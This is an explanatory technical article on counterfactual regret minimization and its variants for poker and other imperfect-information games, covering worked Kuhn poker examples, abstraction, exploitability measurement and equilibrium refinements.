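A poker player makes several decisions per hand without seeing the opponent's cards. An *information set* is all the game positions that the player choosing a move cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has only 12 information sets. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can check or bet 1 chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 chips from the other. If both players check, the player with the higher card wins 1 chip.

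Regret matching could treat a complete plan for the game as a single move, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. CFR instead applies regret matching separately at each information set. It measures each move there by its *counterfactual value*, which is the average payoff weighted by the chance of getting there if the player had tried to. The weight includes the probabilities of the deal and the opponent's moves but leaves out the player's own earlier moves:

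v(I, a) = Σ_z π₋ᵢ(h) · π(ha, z) · u(z)

The sum covers every ending z that can follow move a at information set I. For each z, h is the position in I that leads to it, and π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves needed to reach h. π(ha, z) is the probability of reaching z from h after move a, and u(z) is the player's payoff at z.

For example, suppose the first player has checked a queen and the second player has bet. At the start of training, both players choose each move half the time. The second player has the jack or the king, and each of these deals has a probability of 1/6. Multiplying by the 1/2 chance of the bet gives each position a weight of 1/12. Folding loses 1 chip either way, so its counterfactual value is −1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its value is 0. The current half-and-half strategy is worth −1/12,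 so the regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. In the next iteration, the first player always calls here.

The full algorithm is:

1. Set every regret total to zero and make all moves equally likely.
2. Go through the whole game and calculate the counterfactual value of every move at every information set.
3. Subtract the value of the current strategy at that information set from the value of each move, and add the difference to the move's regret total.
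4. Add the current strategy to a running average, weighted at each information set by the probability that the player's own moves lead there.
5. Use regret matching at every information set to get the next strategy, and return to step 2.

The result of CFR is the average strategy across iterations. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR, since people often expect the result to be the final strategy.

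### Ten iterations of Kuhn poker

With perfect play, the second player wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a range of them, determined by how often that player bets the jack (α in the table). The last column gives the average strategies after ten iterations of the original CFR, which updates both players at once.

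| Decision | Equilibrium | CFR average after 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| First player bets the jack | α, from 0% to 33% | 19% |
| First player bets the queen | 0% | 33% |
| First player bets the king | 3α | 68% |
| First player checks the queen, then calls a bet | α + 33% | 96% |
| Second player bets the jack after a check | 33% | 30% |
| Second player bets the queen after a check | 0% | 38% |
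| Second player calls a bet with the queen | 33% | 89% |

The equilibrium frequencies leave the other player nothing to exploit. After a check, the second player always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. When a first player holding the queen faces a bet, it therefore comes from a king three times in four, and they lose 1 chip on average whether they call or fold.

CFR's strategies keep overshooting these frequencies in one direction and then the other, but their average approaches them. After the first update, both players bet every card whenever they can, because an opponent who plays at random folds to a bet half the time. But both players have also learned to call with queens and kings, so betting the jack now loses money. The first player stops betting it in the fourth iteration and the second player in the fifth.

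| Iterations | Exploitability of the average strategies (chips per hand, average of both seats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.189 |
| 10 | 0.096 |

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. A player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all of that player's information sets, so the two exploitabilities together are at most

L(|I₁| + |I₂|)√k / √T

where |I₁| and |I₂| are the numbers of information sets for each player and k is the largest number of moves at any of them. In Kuhn poker this comes to about 68/√T, or 34/√T averaged over the two seats. After ten iterations the guarantee is that a player loses no more than 10.7 chips per hand to a best response, in a game where nobody can lose more than 2. Guaranteeing the 0.096 that CFR had already reached would take about 125,000 iterations. The bound proves that exploitability goes to zero, but researchers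 have to calculate a best response to find out how exploitable a particular strategy is.

### CFR+ and Cepheus

In the Kuhn example, the first player is slow to start folding queens. During the first four iterations, calling does better, and the regret total for folding drops to −0.83. The second player then stops betting jacks, so every bet after a check comes from a king or queen, and soon only from a king. Folding is then the better move, but its regret total doesn't get back to zero until the ninth iteration.

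CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets negative regret totals to zero in every iteration, so a move can return as soon as it becomes worthwhile. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average and updates the players in turn. Tammelin and colleagues proved that its worst-case bound shrinks at the same rate as CFR's, but it is much faster in practice. On ten random games with 1,000 moves per player, CFR+ reached an exploitability of 0.001 in 83 iterations, while CFR took 510. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, and CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

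Researchers still can't fully explain why updating the players in turn helps. A common explanation is that the second player gains by responding to the first player's newest strategy, which works like an accurate forecast. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this on a family of two-by-two games. One version of the algorithm used the same fresh information only as a temporary forecast, without adding it to the regret totals. That version ended with 5 to 154 times as much total exploitability as the one that updated the players in turn, so forecasting alone doesn't explain the speedup.

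In 2015, Tammelin and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program that used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em. The game had about a thousand times as many information sets as any previously solved hidden-information game. Storing the strategy and regrets would have taken 262 tebibytes, or 10.9 after compression. The researchers divided the play after the second betting round into 110,565 parts and ran the computation on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

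Cepheus reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, just under the 1 mbb/g standard for a practical solution and far below the 135 mbb/g of the best program measured from the 2010 competition. It had to store regrets precisely, because rounding them saves space but can stop exploitability from falling. In tests on a smaller poker game, four of eleven rounding settings failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

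Cepheus plays the strategy from its last iterations, not the average. Experiments had shown that this strategy was improving faster, although the theorem doesn't cover it. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) notes that with the update rule from CFR+, the latest strategy can fail to converge even in a game where each player has three moves to choose from. The paper proves that a modified rule makes the latest strategy converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game where each player moves once.

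### Replacing the table with a neural network

Cepheus stores a number for every move at every information set, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professional players at the two-player version in 2016 and 2017. Both used CFR to recompute their strategy for the current part of the game during play, and DeepStack also used neural networks to estimate the value of positions further ahead. Neither program has a certificate like Cepheus's, because the full game is too large for an exact best-response calculation.

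Other researchers have replaced the table of regrets with a neural network that estimates them from sampled hands. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trained networks to imitate faster successors of CFR+. These successors shrink old regrets as well as removing negative ones. One version multiplies the positive regret carried into iteration t by (t − 1)²/((t − 1)² + 1). This halves the regret in the second iteration but removes only 1% in the eleventh, so the earliest and worst strategies lose influence.

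Counterfactual values are hard for a network to learn because the probability of reaching an information set can vary by many orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues therefore had the network learn how much better each move does once play reaches the information set, without multiplying by the probability that the opponent's moves allow play to get there. Their programs reduced exploitability faster than earlier neural versions of CFR in most of eight small games. In a larger poker game, their programs won about 11 chips per hand against five rule-based opponents, while the earlier versions lost between 2 and 8. But these opponents weren't trying to find the programs' weaknesses.

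CFR may not be the best starting point for neural networks. *Policy-gradient* methods, which are standard in other areas of machine learning, directly adjust a network to make moves more likely when they did better than expected. Researchers had mostly considered them unsuitable for games with hidden information, because two such learners can keep adapting to each other in a cycle without settling on a strategy. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven methods in over 7,000 training runs on five games. Each game has millions of information sets but is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The three standard policy-gradient methods did best overall, and ESCHER, the only neural version of CFR in the comparison, was uncompetitive in all five games.

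Their success depended on a bonus for keeping moves unpredictable. The best settings for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software packages default to between 0 and 0.01. This may explain why Xu and colleagues found that two older policy-gradient methods did poorly beyond Kuhn poker. It is unclear which approach is better, because Xu and colleagues didn't test the three methods that did well for Rudolph and colleagues, and Rudolph's study came before Xu's new versions of CFR.

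When the table fits in memory, CFR still performs far better. Rudolph and colleagues also ran several exact algorithms for 512 iterations on the same games, in which a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Algorithm | Exploitability in Abrupt Dark Hex (3×3) | Exploitability in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.0296 | 0.0108 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |

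Both are board games in which players can't see each other's moves. Rudolph and colleagues separately tested one of the policy-gradient methods and estimated its exploitability after 10 million training steps at about 0.20 in the first game and 0.14 in the second. Both figures are more than a hundred times those for discounted CFR. The neural network learns only from the games it samples, while the exact algorithms go through every position in each iteration.

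### CFR variants found by AI

AI systems can now improve the algorithm itself. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to modify CFR+. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and automatic tests select the best versions. It could change how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The tests scored each version by the exploitability remaining in four small games.

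The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability after 1,000 iterations in 15 of 18 games when compared with established versions of CFR. Li and colleagues then removed most of its complications. The simpler version, WOP-CFR, still had the lowest exploitability in 14 games when compared with the same established versions, and its changes to CFR are easy to describe:

- It leaves the first 500 strategies out of the average.
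- It shrinks negative regrets by at least half in every iteration, so the algorithm quickly forgets that a move used to be bad.
- It adds a forecast of the next regrets before choosing a strategy, and relies on the forecast less as training continues.

Leaving out the early strategies mattered most in games outside the four used for scoring. When VAD-CFR included them in the average, its exploitability in those games was typically about a hundred times higher. The reason may be that early strategies keep the average away from equilibrium. In the Kuhn example, the first player's average strategy still bets the queen 33% of the time after ten iterations, mostly because of the first four. Averaging only the last six would lower this to 12.5%, closer to the equilibrium frequency of zero.

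Neither algorithm comes with a proof that its exploitability goes to zero. Li and colleagues scored every candidate with an exact best-response calculation, so their largest test game had 347,810 information sets, far fewer than limit hold'em.

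## What happens when the exploiter sees less than the real opponent?

Before researchers could run a computation as large as the one behind Cepheus, they solved a smaller version of hold'em and used the solution in the real game. CFR trained each player against an opponent with the same simplified view of the cards. That opponent could win almost nothing from the finished strategy, but a best response that used the exact cards could win hundreds of mbb/g. Giving the training opponent the full view removed most of this weakness in limit hold'em, although the less exploitable strategies did worse against other programs.

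### Making the game smaller

An *abstraction* is a smaller version of a game, made by treating similar positions or bets as the same. According to *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009), the best algorithms of the time could handle games with up to about 10^12 states. Two-player limit hold'em has almost a million times as many.

A card abstraction sorts hands into buckets, and the agent plays every hand in a bucket the same way. One common method ranks hands by their chance of winning after the remaining cards are dealt, then divides the ranking into equal parts. With ten buckets per round, the abstract game has 57 million information sets, compared with roughly 10^13 in the full game.

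No-limit programs also need a betting abstraction, which keeps only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot and all of a player's chips ("all-in"). If the opponent bets some other amount, the agent has to translate it into one of these sizes. For example, it may treat a bet of 5 chips into a pot of 4 as a pot-sized bet. The pot now holds 9 chips, but the agent continues with a strategy meant for a pot of 8. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) describes abstracting, solving and translating as the dominant approach to such games.

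### The first exact measurements

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues published a best-response calculation that runs on the full game, so it finds a strategy's weaknesses whichever abstraction produced it. The table shows exploitability and the average result against Rockhopper, the tournament winner, for the seven programs they measured from the 2010 competition.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
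|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (tournament version) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Four programs lost less than 10 mbb/g to Rockhopper, so match results barely separated them from the winner or from each other. But a best response would win almost three times as much from PULPO as from the less exploitable version of Hyperborean. Both versions of Hyperborean were less than half as exploitable as Rockhopper, yet narrowly lost to it. The two measures sometimes agree. When Johanson repeated the measurements for the 2012 competition, the winner, Slumbot, was also the least exploitable of the four programs he measured, at 91 mbb/g.

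### Overfitting to a simplified opponent

As CFR runs, a strategy's exploitability keeps falling toward zero in the abstract game, but in the real game it falls quickly at first and then starts to rise. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, measured this in a ten-bucket abstraction of limit hold'em. Real exploitability reached a low of 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on 48 processors, and further computation raised it to 305. In another abstraction of the same size, it rose from 241 to 289.

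They call this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Here the extra iterations fit the strategy more closely to an opponent that, unlike a real one, can't tell apart the hands in a bucket.

If the exact solution of the abstract game isn't the best strategy for the real one, solving a slightly wrong game might do no harm. The 2011 study found an example by accident. The designers of Polaris, a program that beat professional players at limit hold'em in 2008, wanted aggressive strategies to use against weak opponents, so they ran CFR with false payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for the winner of each hand. Unexpectedly, this made the strategies slightly less exploitable under the real payoffs. In a later test with a smaller abstraction, exploitability was 267 mbb/g with the correct payoffs and 261 with a 4% bonus.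 Johanson and colleagues suggest that the false payoffs may mask some of the errors that abstraction introduces, but they didn't establish the cause. The improvement is tiny compared with what a better training opponent achieves.

### A finer view can produce a worse player

Waugh and colleagues tested researchers' assumption that a more detailed abstraction would give a better strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, where they could solve both the abstract games and the full one. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting the dealer reveals a shared card. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins.

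In the abstractions below, the agent learns whether it has a pair but not which shared card came up. The figures are its exploitability in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is 2 chips.

| What the agent can tell about its private card | Training opponent has the same view | Training opponent has the full view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 756 | 219 |
| Whether it is a king | 272 | 69 |
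| Exactly which card it is | 360 | 55 |

Once both players could tell a jack from a queen, the agent's exploitability rose from 272 to 360. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game scored 358, so an unlucky choice of equilibrium explains little of the rise. Against an opponent with the full view, each improvement in the agent's own view lowered its exploitability.

The training opponent's view could matter more than the agent's. Waugh and colleagues also trained an agent with the full view against opponents with various limited views, and its exploitability was between 346 and 491. An agent that knew nothing about its own card until the shared card arrived had a lower exploitability, 219, when its training opponent had the full view.

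Betting abstractions had the same problem. In a no-limit version of Leduc, players could at first only bet all-in, and were then allowed pot-sized bets too. This change raised exploitability from 238 to 373 thousandths of a chip when both players used the abstraction, but lowered it from 5.7 to 2.8 thousandths against a full-view opponent.

A small game from the same paper shows how this happens. The agent chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the table gives the agent's winnings.

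| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the training opponent can only play c. If the agent can only play row B, it wins 5 in training and at least 5 against any real opponent. If the agent can also play row A, training will move it to A, which wins 8 against c. A real opponent will then play d, and the agent will win nothing.

Giving the training opponent another move can also make the agent do worse against the real one. In the full game, the agent's best strategy is to play B eight times in nine, which guarantees 5.33. If the training opponent has only a and b, any strategy that plays B at least five times in eight is optimal, including this one. If the training opponent also has c, the only optimal strategy is to play B six times in eleven. A real opponent can then hold the agent to 3.27 by playing d, a worse result than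 any of the previously optimal strategies would give.

Waugh and colleagues proved that a finer abstraction can't make the agent more exploitable if the training opponent has every option of the full game. The agent's result in training is then its worst-case result in the full game. A finer abstraction only adds strategies for the agent to choose from, so the best worst-case result it can achieve can't get worse.

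Johanson and colleagues' 2011 measurements in limit hold'em were more reassuring, because larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four abstraction methods they tried. Overfitting still occurred, but Waugh and colleagues' theorem suggested a remedy for both problems.

### CFR-BR

The obstacle was memory. Running CFR for an opponent with the full view of limit hold'em would have taken about 140 terabytes for that player alone. The 2012 paper avoids this with an algorithm called CFR-BR, short for CFR against a best response:

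1. The agent keeps its abstraction and updates its strategy with CFR as usual.
2. The opponent distinguishes every hand. Instead of accumulating regrets, it plays a best response to the agent's current strategy in each iteration, so the program doesn't have to store anything about the opponent from one iteration to the next.
3. Calculating a complete best response is far too slow to repeat thousands of times. Each iteration therefore deals one random set of the first four shared cards and calculates the best response only for the play that can follow. The program then discards it.
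4. In the first two betting rounds, a best response would depend on every possible set of later cards. The opponent uses CFR there instead, still with its full view.

This version needs about 1 gigabyte for the opponent. It works because the link between low regret and low exploitability holds no matter how the two players keep their regret low. A player who best-responds in every iteration never has positive regret, since no fixed strategy could have done better in any iteration. The agent's regret shrinks as in ordinary CFR. Its average strategy therefore approaches the least exploitable one its abstraction can represent.

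| Abstraction | Information sets | Exploitability with CFR (mbb/g) | Exploitability with CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round, remembers earlier buckets | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets per round, forgets earlier buckets | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean's 2011 competition abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

The agent uses the same abstraction in both columns, so the difference comes from its training opponent. In the first row, roughly 212 of the 305 mbb/g came from the opponent's limited view and 93 from the agent's. Johanson and colleagues also trained an agent with only two buckets per round, whose strategy would fit on a floppy disk. Its exploitability was 218 mbb/g, lower than five of the seven programs from 2010.

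CFR-BR was tested on a two-round version of hold'em small enough to run CFR directly with a full-view opponent. With one abstraction, ordinary CFR ended with an exploitability of 144 mbb/g. CFR against the full-view opponent and CFR-BR both ended at 81 mbb/g, as the theory predicts.

The exploitability that remains after CFR-BR comes from the agent's own inability to tell hands apart, which a stronger exploiter can't fix. In a later experiment, Johanson gave the agent an exact view of the first three betting rounds and about two million buckets in the last. The computation used around two terabytes of memory and produced an agent exploitable for 26.6 mbb/g. He concluded that abstraction at this scale wouldn't reach 1 mbb/g, a level Cepheus reached without abstraction.

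### The price of safety

The CFR-BR strategies lost to the CFR strategies from the same abstractions by 17 to 26 mbb/g. They also lost more than the CFR strategies did to Hyperborean's 2011 program, which used an abstraction a hundred times larger. CFR finds an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no strategy from that abstraction can beat it on average. CFR-BR gives up some winnings to protect against a best response that distinguishes every hand, but none of the programs in these matches played such a response.

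Johanson notes a milder form of the same effect when one player's abstraction is only somewhat finer than the other's. The player with the finer abstraction tends to become more exploitable but wins more from a wide range of weak opponents, while the other player becomes less exploitable and wins less.

How much safety a player must give up to win more from a weak opponent depends on how the player exploits that opponent. Against the earlier player who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, a crude approach is to play the even mixture 90% of the time and paper the other 10%. This wins 0.025 points per game and has an exploitability of 0.1. A better approach starts from the even mixture and moves 10 percentage points from scissors to paper. This wins 0.05 points per game with the same exploitability.

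*Restricted Nash response* is a general method for finding such trade-offs. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, explain that it solves a modified game that starts with a random choice. With probability p, the opponent must follow a fixed model of its past play. Otherwise, the opponent can play whatever works best against the agent. The agent doesn't know which case it is in. When p is 0, the agent learns an equilibrium, and when p is 1, it learns a best response to the model. Values in between give strategies that win as much as possible from the modelled opponent for a given level of exploitability.

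A related method did well against people. Between 2007 and 2009, visitors to a poker training website played for play money against several University of Alberta programs. Johanson reports that the 2008 version of Polaris won 120 mbb/g. The researchers then built a counter-strategy from a million of the visitors' hands, treating all the visitors as one opponent. It won 341 mbb/g with a coarser card abstraction. The comparison isn't controlled, because the players who chose to face the counter-strategy may have been weaker.

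*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a neural network to adapt during play by taking earlier hands against the same opponent into account. In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, it won significantly more from weak hand-written opponents with obvious faults, while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies. Small faults can add up too. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests its methods in Leduc against opponents whose mistakes are spread across all their decisions rather than concentrated in one blunder. A best response wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from them.

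### Local best response in no-limit poker

For full no-limit hold'em, where an exact best-response calculation isn't feasible, Lisý and Bowling built a simple exploiter called *local best response*, which plays ordinary hands against a program and has access to its strategy. At each turn it does the following:

1. It works out how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of private cards, given how the program would have played each of them so far.
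2. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the program would fold, and its own chance of winning if the program stays in.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and the exploiter has a 50% chance of winning. Checking is worth 5. If the exploiter bets 10, the program folds 40% of the time. The exploiter wins 45% of the remaining hands, gaining 20 when it wins and losing 10 when it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1, so the exploiter bets.

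Because this exploiter follows the rules of poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tried it with different sets of options, and in some tests they only let it check or call in the first two rounds. The table shows how much it won in mbb/g.

| Options for the exploiter | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
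|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |

Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, losing an average of only 12 and 17 mbb/g in their matches there. Against local best response, both lost more than 3,000 mbb/g (3 big blinds per hand), over four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

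Most of the losses came from the card abstraction. The competition programs lost heavily even to pot-sized and all-in bets, which their strategies almost always covered without translation. By contrast, Full Cards, which Lisý and Bowling included for comparison, distinguished every hand but had learned to deal only with those two bets. An exact best response limited to the same bets would win 90 mbb/g from it, but local best response won 2,403 mbb/g by betting other amounts.

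The last row shows how much the measured loss depends on the exploiter's skill. When the exploiter had 56 bet sizes from the start, it bet big too early, and the programs folded before they had put much money in. Slumbot lost only 763 mbb/g this way, about a fifth of what it lost when the same exploiter waited.

DeepStack was the first program in these tests to withstand local best response. Because it recalculates its strategy during play, it doesn't need to round an unexpected bet to one in a stored strategy. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the exploiter lost at least 350 mbb/g in every setting, including those with 56 bet sizes. This is good evidence that DeepStack avoided the earlier programs' worst weaknesses, but it doesn't set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. Local best response also lost to Full Cards when the exploiter used the wrong bets. In a test by Timbers and colleagues,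 local best response found only 65% of the exploitability of a player who moves at random, while an exploiter trained by reinforcement learning found 99%.

Stronger exploiters have since shown that some programs can lose more than was previously known. Milec and colleagues built one that looks further ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. In full no-limit hold'em, it won significantly more from Slumbot than did a trained exploiter like the one Timbers and colleagues used.

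Exploitability can be measured exactly in no-limit flop hold'em, a smaller game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) used it to test a program that recalculates its strategy after a bet missing from its abstraction, but looks only a limited distance ahead. When the simulated opponent had one fixed strategy beyond that point, the program was more exploitable than one that only translated the bet. When the simulated opponent could choose among several strategies, exploitability fell close to the level the program would have reached if its original abstraction had included the bet.

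## Does the pressure reach situations that never come up in play?

An agent can have zero exploitability and still make obvious mistakes in situations that a best-responding opponent avoids. These mistakes don't raise that opponent's winnings, so they don't add to exploitability, and training that only reduces exploitability may leave them in place.

### A mistake that costs nothing

Suppose an opponent can stay out, which gives both players 0, or enter. If it enters, the agent chooses between A, which wins 2 points from the opponent, and B, which wins 1. The opponent loses by entering either way, so its best response is to stay out, and the game value is 0. An agent that would choose B is therefore unexploitable, even though B is worse than A. Choosing a third move that won nothing would also leave the agent unexploitable. Only a move that lost points would make it exploitable, because the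 opponent would then gain by entering.

An exploiter therefore constrains the agent's behaviour in situations that never arise, but only enough to make it unprofitable for an opponent to reach them. Sometimes only one behaviour meets that condition. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player never bets, yet the second player must still plan to call a bet with the queen exactly a third of the time. The first player could profit from betting a jack if the second called less often, and from betting a king if the second called more often.

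The choice between A and B matters once opponents make mistakes. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) points out that an equilibrium strategy may give back everything the agent gained from an opponent's mistake. Here, B gives back half. An equilibrium strategy can also pass up the chance to gain from a later mistake. *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, 2014) describes an agent that can end the game with 0 or let the opponent decide whether the agent gets 0 or 1. Both moves are consistent with equilibrium, but the agent can gain from an opponent's mistake only if it chooses the second.

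### What CFR learns from one visit

CFR multiplies the value of each move by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to the position. The table shows the first iteration for an agent that starts by choosing A and B equally often.

| | Opponent chooses In half the time | Opponent always chooses Out |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted value of A | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted value of B | 0.5 | 0 |
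| Weighted value of the agent's current strategy | 0.75 | 0 |
| Regret for A | +0.25 | 0 |
| Regret for B | −0.25 | 0 |
| Agent's next strategy | Always A | A half the time |

In ordinary CFR, the opponent also starts by choosing each move half the time. The opponent loses 1.5 on average by entering, so it always chooses Out from the second iteration on, and the agent's regrets stop changing. By then the agent has switched to A, so after 100 iterations its average strategy chooses B only 0.5% of the time.

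Regret matching would have switched entirely to A even if the opponent had entered only 0.1% of the time in the first iteration, because the regrets would have been +0.0005 for A and −0.0005 for B. But an opponent that plays a best response in every iteration, as in the basic form of CFR-BR, chooses Out from the start, so the agent keeps choosing B half the time however long the training lasts.

A is better than B no matter why the opponent entered, but in poker the best reply usually depends on which hands the opponent would hold. Early in training, the opponent still plays almost at random, so the agent learns a reply suited to near-random play. If the opponent then stops reaching this situation, the agent keeps that reply.

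Programs can save time by ignoring positions that never come up in play. Brown and Sandholm (2016), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*, explain that a position adds nothing to a player's regret in an iteration where the opponent has no chance of moving there. CFR can skip that position and everything that follows it, which has made the algorithm up to 30 times faster in some games.

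Positions that the agent itself avoids can still get full weight, because the weight leaves out the agent's own moves. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which a player can take 1 point immediately or continue to a second choice between 1 point and 0. If the player starts by choosing at random, continuing earns only 0.5 on average, so CFR makes the player take the point immediately from the second iteration on. The second choice keeps its full weight, so the player's strategy there still switches to the better move.

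However, the average strategy can lack this correction because it gives no weight to iterations where the player's own moves never lead to the position. In this example only the first iteration counts, so the average strategy still chooses 0 half the time at the second decision. This does no harm unless the player continues by accident.

A *counterfactual best response* is a best response that also makes the best choice in positions that the player's own earlier moves avoid. In Ganzfried's example, it must take the point at the second choice, while an ordinary best response can do anything there. In the In and Out example, a counterfactual best response can still include either A or B, because both have a counterfactual value of zero against an opponent who never enters.

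### When nobody exploits the mistake

The same gap exists in any training loss that measures only what an exploiter wins. If the exploiter can't profit from entering a situation, the loss is the same whether the agent would act well or badly there. The pressure also weakens as the agent improves, since a good exploiter leaves a situation once it stops being profitable. The agent's behavior there then depends on its starting point and what it learned earlier.

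If even an exact best response can't exploit an agent, the agent's mistakes in situations that never come up in play can only make it miss extra winnings. A weaker exploiter may avoid a situation only because it hasn't found the winning reply, so the agent can still lose there, as superhuman Go programs did.

The guarantee also depends on the payoffs staying the same. Suppose a new rule makes the agent pay the opponent 1.5 for entering. An agent that chooses A now wins 0.5 when the opponent enters, so the opponent still stays out. An agent that chooses B loses 0.5. Both agents had zero exploitability under the old rule, but only the one that chooses A still does under the new rule.

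### Forcing small mistakes

One remedy, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975, is to make both players choose every move with at least some small probability. If the opponent has to enter at least 1% of the time, A earns the agent at least 0.01 more per game than B, so in equilibrium the agent chooses A as often as the rules allow. The strategies that these equilibria approach as the minimum probability shrinks toward zero are called *trembling-hand* equilibria. In this game's only trembling-hand equilibrium, the agent chooses A.

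There are several versions, which differ in whose mistakes a player expects. In an *extensive-form perfect* equilibrium, players allow for their own future mistakes, so the player in Ganzfried's example takes the point immediately rather than risk a slip by continuing. In a *quasi-perfect* equilibrium, players allow only for mistakes by others, so this player can either take the point immediately or continue. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) assumes that only a human opponent makes mistakes, since a program can carry out its strategy exactly. The resulting equilibrium takes less computation to find.

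The mistakes the opponent is assumed to make also affect what the agent learns. In a game that Čermák and colleagues call Matching Pennies on Christmas morning, the opponent hides a coin as heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 point by guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. Before the guess, the opponent can also give the agent 1 point, which is always a mistake. If the opponent makes this mistake equally often with heads and tails, either guess is equally good after the gift. But if mistakes that lose more points are much rarer, the agent shouldn't always guess heads. The opponent would then lose fewer points by giving the gift with tails, so most gifts would come with tails and the agent should guess tails. The agent avoids this problem only by guessing each side half the time.

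Some ways of forcing mistakes don't work. Farina and Sandholm tried giving every sequence of a player's moves the same minimum probability. In one small game, this made a player choose losing 2 as often as winning 1, even as the minimum shrank toward zero. The player wanted to avoid that part of the game, so it gave both sequences the minimum probability, which made them equally likely.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm measured the benefit of forced mistakes in two versions of Leduc hold'em, with three and five card ranks. They used CFR+ and measured the agent's highest regret at any information set, assuming play had reached it. Without forced mistakes, this regret was about a hundred times higher in the larger game and more than ten times higher in the smaller one. A minimum probability of 0.5% to 1% per move worked best. With 0.1%, the algorithm learned slowly in rarely visited positions, and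 with 5% or more, the forced mistakes themselves hurt the agent's results.

Forced mistakes barely slowed the early progress toward zero exploitability, but eventually stopped it. An agent that must sometimes fold a king in Kuhn poker will always be exploitable. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the minimum probability of each action during training. Exact methods avoid the trade-off, and Ganzfried lists nine kinds of refined equilibrium that are computable in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games. But the early exact algorithms needed such precise numbers that they were impractical. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* introduced one that was several orders of magnitude faster.

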